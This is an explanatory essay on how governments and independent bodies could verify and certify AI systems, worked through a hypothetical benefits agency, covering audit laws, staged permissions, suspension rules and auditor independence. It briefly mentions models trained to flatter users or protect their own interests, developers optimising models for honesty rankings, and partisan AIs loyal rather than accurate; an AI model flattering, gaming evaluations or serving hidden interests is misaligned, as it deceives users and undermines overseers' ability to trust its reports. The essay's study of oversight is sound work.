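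Koskinen answered that legal liability is different from being able to explain, on request, why a tool classified a particular case as it did. She seems right about the parent, who may pay for a broken window even though nobody would take the child's word for how it broke. But in *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters compares a model with a neuroradiologist diagnosing Alzheimer's disease, who can point to features of the scan, describe her training and cite her record. Software can produce a similar explanation for a model, and developers can test that explanation by masking the features it highlights and checking whether the model's performance drops. Peters thinks trust should vary with how much uncertainty remains.

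*Of opaque oracles* uses AlphaFold2, which predicts protein shapes, as a counterexample to Koskinen. Biologists had good evidence of its accuracy from CASP, a contest in which teams predict structures that laboratories have worked out but not yet published. The organisers could score AlphaFold2's predictions without understanding the network.

Peters's position is strong wherever an institution can score the outputs in this way. Koskinen's worry still applies to choices that no contest can score, such as how many wrongful grants are acceptable in the benefits system to avoid one wrongful denial. Peters also concedes that the bodies that check AI may not yet be as powerful as those that check scientists.

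### Finnveden's two lists of norms

In his August 2024 essay for Forethought, Finnveden separates AI systems that do original research from those that answer people's questions, and proposes norms for each.

| AI as a producer of knowledge | AI as a communicator |
|---|---|
| Minimal censorship of its results | Developers publish how their models decide what to say |
| Openness about how it reached them | Independent evaluators report on its truthfulness |
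| A non-partisan agency that advises the government using AI, or reviews the AI that government uses | Nobody may pay a company to make its AI favour them |
| As many people as possible have a competent verifier they can trust | An AI may not systematically contradict itself to different audiences |
| Good tests of its judgement, backed by a record on real questions | Any ban on falsehoods must be hard to use for political ends |

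The last of these norms is the hardest to satisfy. Finnveden thinks a law against blatant falsehoods could be good if courts applied it reasonably and set a high threshold for "blatant", but very bad if it became a political tool. The Horizon scandal shows how that could happen without a change in the law's wording. In 2015 the Post Office insisted that its accounting system, Horizon, was robust, and hundreds of convictions supported that claim. If a chatbot had said then that Horizon was reporting shortfalls that didn't exist, a regulator who relied on court judgments would have had grounds to punish the developer for a true statement.

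Chatbots give so many answers that a government could also abuse its power by prosecuting selectively. If a chatbot gives 100 million answers a day and one in 10,000 contains a blatant falsehood, the regulator has 10,000 offences a day to choose from. The government could pursue the falsehoods that embarrass it and ignore those that flatter it, and each prosecution would still be justified on its own facts. Developers would learn to make their models avoid subjects the government cares about.

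The rule against contradictory answers is harder to abuse because a regulator can enforce it with consistency tests, which need no answer key. But a developer can comply by giving everyone the same wrong answer, so the rule can't replace a truthfulness test. The rule against paid favour is even simpler because investigators can look for the payment.

### How the proposed bodies would work

| Proposal | Who runs it | What it receives | What it issues | Who can overrule it |
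|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency modelled on the Congressional Budget Office | Non-partisan officials | Policy questions, or access to the AI that government uses | Advice, or a finding on whether that AI is neutral and honest | Politicians, who can ignore it |
| Plural verifiers | Organisations with different political allegiances | A developer's claims, with enough access to check them | Separate findings | Nobody, though they can contradict one another |
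| Truthfulness evaluators | Independent testers | Models' answers and, ideally, access to their internal workings | Public reports and rankings | Nobody, though developers and users can ignore them |
| Framework of Marchal and colleagues | Public bodies, with experts, educators and community representatives | Records of how an AI reached its claims | Minimum standards, corrections and retractions | Left open |

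#### An agency like the Congressional Budget Office

Congress created the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) in 1974, partly to depend less on figures from the president's budget office. The leaders of the two chambers appoint its director for a four-year term. The office estimates what bills would cost, but it does not recommend policies and cannot block a bill. Finnveden cites a survey in which more than 30 economists agreed that its forecasts had been credible for both parties' bills, and none disagreed.

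His AI version would use the most advanced models to advise on policy, making the government less dependent on AI companies' own advisers and less likely to receive partisan advice from a system built under the president. Alternatively, the government could require all the AI it uses to be neutral and honest, and have a non-partisan body verify this. The second design suits the benefits agency better, because its director needs someone to check the vendor's system rather than give another opinion on each claim.

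Politicians can get round such a body by changing the baseline, as Senate Republicans did in 2025. The CBO estimated that the Senate's tax and spending bill would add about $3.3 trillion to deficits over ten years. Senate Republicans preferred a baseline that assumed expiring tax cuts would continue, which made the bill appear to save about $500 billion, so they didn't have to dispute the office's arithmetic. A minister could make a poor benefits system look good in the same way, by comparing it with the agency's worst year, so the law that creates a certifier should also specify the comparison it must use.

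#### Verifiers from different political camps

No single body will persuade everyone, so plural verification relies on several. Finnveden would have organisations with different allegiances check one central project or, as in Shulman's proposal, train their own AIs and compare the answers. What each organisation can verify depends on its resources. One that builds AI could repeat a developer's main experiments, or even a whole training run. A claimants' charity could not repeat a training run, but it could reread 500 denied files. Finnveden suggests working out what government auditors, opposition parties and foreign allies would each need.

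The verifiers also need a rule for combining their findings. Suppose a conservative think tank, a trade union, a university and a claimants' charity examine the benefits system. Each reaches the right conclusion 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. All four will approve a sound system only 66% of the time, but at least three will approve it 95% of the time. Requiring only three approvals is therefore the better way to reach a correct decision. But if the trade union is the one that objects, its members will have no more reason to trust the system than before. The union should have to publish the cases behind its objection so the other verifiers can re-examine them.

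*Who Checks the Fact Checkers* supports this kind of open dispute, favouring many intermediaries who challenge one another rather than a centralised arrangement. It distinguishes experts' trust in one another from non-experts' trust in experts, which it argues depends on human intermediaries. Koskinen and Peters are debating trust among experts, so a claimant could accept everything Peters says and still have no reason to believe the agency's auditor.

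#### Evaluators of truthfulness

Finnveden's evaluators would publish what share of a model's statements are clearly true, debatable or clearly false, along with evidence of dishonesty and contradictions. They would also test whether people answer questions on a topic better or worse after discussing it with the AI. For example, if claimants answer 60% of questions about the benefit rules correctly before a conversation and 52% afterwards, the AI is misleading them, even if an evaluator can't find a false sentence in the transcripts.

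Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) proposes public rankings of models' honesty, bias and tendency to flatter. Most users would never read them, but journalists might, and developers could train their models to score better. The essay suggests changing the tests from time to time so that developers don't simply optimise for them. A model ranked first for honesty could still misread medical records, so these rankings would be more useful for general chatbots than for the benefits agency, which needs to know about errors on its own claims.

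#### Public standards and retractions

Marchal and colleagues want the public to help set the error limits an AI must meet before it may act alone in fields such as medicine and law. Each AI agent would carry a secure digital credential showing who owns it and which model version it runs on. Developers would log significant updates publicly and retract outputs that turned out to be false. Libraries and universities would maintain "knowledge sanctuaries", which are protected collections that people have checked and can use to judge AI claims.

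Retraction would add something the other proposals lack, but it has to cover the decisions people based on the retracted output. Later studies can still cite a paper after a journal marks it as retracted. If a vendor admits its system misread a type of blood test, the benefits agency using it has to find every claimant it denied because of that reading. Marchal and colleagues don't say which body could order this. They acknowledge that detailed records of who produced what could enable surveillance, and the agency would be keeping those records alongside people's medical histories.

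### What exists by late 2026

Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes two laws on AI auditing that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. From 2029, AB 1405 will require anyone conducting a "covered AI audit" to be registered with the state. Auditors may not have interests that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity, and they may not review their own earlier work. Nor may they assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, held material responsibility at the audited company for the subject of the audit. They must keep their reports for at least ten years. SB 813 adds a voluntary higher tier of state-approved verification organisations.

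Neither law requires companies to have an audit, but an audit can help reduce a company's liability if its AI does harm. On 18 September Newsom ordered officials to meet some of the deadlines about a year early. His order also raises the possibility of placing verification organisations inside the companies that build the most advanced models.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, one of the sponsors, said that industry could not be left to "grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that California was creating its own regime while national and international standards were still developing. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both bills.

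The laws define a covered audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. The benefits vendor could pass one by showing that it had followed its published safety plan and reported incidents on time. The auditor would have no reason to discover that the system is right on only 76% of psychiatric claims, unless some other law set a standard for accuracy. If the vendor advertised its product as "independently audited", many buyers would probably assume that it was accurate.

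In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match this. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

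These measures mainly address whether developers control their models safely. None requires anyone to measure how often a model's verdicts are right in a particular use. Embedded evaluators would be well placed to discover that a company had trained its model to flatter users or protect its own interests, but they would not know that an agency's records were badly scanned.

Medical regulators come closer to certifying verdicts. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises AI diagnostic tools for a stated use, such as flagging suspected strokes on brain scans. But it authorises many devices because they are substantially equivalent to an earlier one, so authorisation doesn't mean that a product has been through a trial like MASAI.

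### Extending trust in stages

The benefits agency could start by giving the system very little authority and add more as evidence comes in.

| Stage | What the system may do | What the agency needs before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | Return verdicts that examiners see only after deciding the claim | Fewer errors than the staff in each group of conditions |
| Physical claims at one office | Settle grants after a short check of the file | Six months without a rise in errors, and examiners who catch most planted mistakes |
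| Physical claims at all offices | The same, for 12 months at a time | A new review before each renewal |
| Psychiatric claims | Nothing yet | A later version that passes its own trial |

Permission to use a system should lapse unless someone renews it, because officials rarely get round to ending an arrangement that seems to work. An expiry date means the system's supporters have to produce fresh evidence, whereas otherwise its critics have to prove that something is wrong, as the subpostmasters had to. The vendor should not get an automatic extension by delivering its data late.

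### When to suspend the system

The agency's draft rule ends the permission if the system makes more errors than the staff did in any group of conditions. On physical claims, the system is wrong 4% of the time and the staff were wrong 15% of the time, so the system's error rate could more than triple before the rule took effect. An earlier alarm would help, and the panel could base one on a monthly recheck of 400 randomly chosen physical claims. It should find about 16 errors if the error rate hasn't changed. If the alarm goes off at 29 errors or more, an unchanged system will trigger it in roughly one month out of 500. If the error rate has doubled to 8%, the alarm has about a three in four chance of going off in the first month.

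Suspending the system at that point would be a mistake, though, because even at 8% it makes a little over half as many errors as the staff who would take over all its claims. When the alarm goes off, the agency should instead stop any expansion and investigate. If one type of claim turns out to be responsible, the agency can withdraw the system from those claims alone.

Immediate suspension makes sense when the agency can no longer rely on the measured error rate, as when the vendor has changed the model without notice, hidden a known fault or refused the auditors access. It also makes sense when the investigation finds an error with much worse consequences than average, such as a denial based on another person's file. The norm should name the official who can order a suspension, and that official should not be the person who chose the system.

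Withdrawing permission protects only future claimants. If a fault began three months before anyone noticed it, the system has already judged about 20,000 physical claims in that time. The agency can identify those claims if it recorded which version judged each one, and the credentials proposed by Marchal and colleagues would help with this. It should reopen the denials first and pay arrears without waiting for appeals.

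### Keeping people who can take over

The agency can suspend the system only if somebody else can do the work. If the agency keeps only enough trained examiners for a tenth of its physical claims, a three-month suspension will leave about 18,000 people waiting for a decision. The director would then face great pressure to switch the system back on, whatever the auditors had found.

To keep its examiners in practice, the agency could have them decide a random tenth of physical claims before seeing the system's verdict. Examiners are wrong more often than the system, so if their decisions always stood, there would be about 880 extra errors a year. Sending the disagreements to a second examiner would avoid many of those errors. The agency could also use these claims to check whether the system was still better than people. The US Department of Veterans Affairs can't make that comparison from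 its published figures.

Nobody knows whether a tenth is enough practice. Aviation has faced the same problem for longer. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often, warning that constant use of automated flight systems could weaken their ability to recover an aircraft in trouble. Examiners, like pilots, should also practise on unusual cases, since a random tenth of routine claims will contain few.

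The extra staff will look like waste in every year that the system works well. A finance ministry trying to save money will want to cut them first, so the norm should be that the system may operate only while a minimum number of qualified examiners remain on staff.

### Certifiers that depend on the companies they certify

Developers have most of the expertise and all of the access to their systems, so a certifier may end up depending on them. The FAA had delegated much of the work of certifying the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. China grounded the plane the day after the second crash, the European Union a day later, and the FAA the day after that. Having several authorities that could withdraw permission independently helped, which is an argument for having more than one verifier of AI.

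Who pays the auditor matters as well. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. For about half of 473 factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories reduced their pollution.

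California's conflict-of-interest rules address part of this problem. They bar an auditor whose interests would be expected to impair its objectivity, but they might not bar one that takes an ordinary fee from the audited company and hopes to be hired again. The benefits agency could follow the Gujarat experiment more closely by requiring the vendor to pay into a fund and letting an outside body assign the tester. However, auditing AI differs from measuring smoke because few organisations have the skills, and many of their staff will have worked for developers or hope to.

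### Attacks on the certifier and rival AIs

A politician who loses an argument to a certified AI has a reason to attack the certifier. *Design Sketches* predicts that when a tool rates public figures on their past reliability, those with poor ratings will call it unreliable and may build rival tools that rate them better. Forethought thinks outsiders must therefore be able to audit the method, and perhaps individual ratings too. An audit would help journalists and judges settle a dispute, but many of the politician's supporters will never look at it.

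In October 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an AI-written rival to Wikipedia, which Musk had accused of left-wing bias. AI advisers could divide in a similar way, with each camp using one that confirms its views and warns against the others. Finnveden fears that some people will ask their AI assistants to protect them from being persuaded of views they now find reprehensible, even if those views are correct. Communities might also press their members to use such filters. The people who most needed a certifier's report would then not see it.

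Finnveden's hope that different camps' AIs would converge depends on each camp wanting an accurate AI. A party may want an accurate AI for planning a campaign in private, but want the version it offers its supporters to be loyal to the party. Verifiers could expose the difference by having both camps' systems forecast the same events, although a party can decline to take part.

Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, tries to avoid partisan distrust by adding a correction to a post only if readers across the political spectrum find it helpful. *Design Sketches* proposes extending this to the rest of the internet, with AI writing the notes at an estimated cost of 1 to 10 cents for a typical post. Requiring agreement across the spectrum protects readers from corrections that serve one side, but it also blocks true corrections that one side rejects, so the system works worst on the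 most divisive questions.

Rival AIs are less of a threat to the benefits agency, because it mostly handles individual medical claims and a court can order it to produce its records. A new government could still abolish the certifier or appoint a loyal director. Fixed terms, published data and a statutory duty to explain any suspension would make such moves more visible but would not prevent them.

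### Reviews that take longer than model releases

If a review takes six months and the vendor releases a new version every three, the approved version will be two releases old by the time the agency can use it. If each release cuts errors by a tenth, staying two versions behind would cause about 600 extra errors a year on physical claims. An unreviewed release that doubled the error rate from 4% to 8% would cause 3,200 extra errors if nobody noticed for a year. On those figures, waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of such a failure is more than about one in six, so a slow review of every minor update could easily do more harm than good.

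The FDA offers a partial solution. A manufacturer can submit a plan that describes which changes it expects to make to an AI device, how it will test them and what results they must achieve. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The benefits agency could similarly accept an update that passes a test on the claims its panel has already judged and a sample of recent ones. A new type of model or a new group of conditions would still need a full trial. The contract should also require the vendor to keep the approved version running until the agency has finished testing its replacement.
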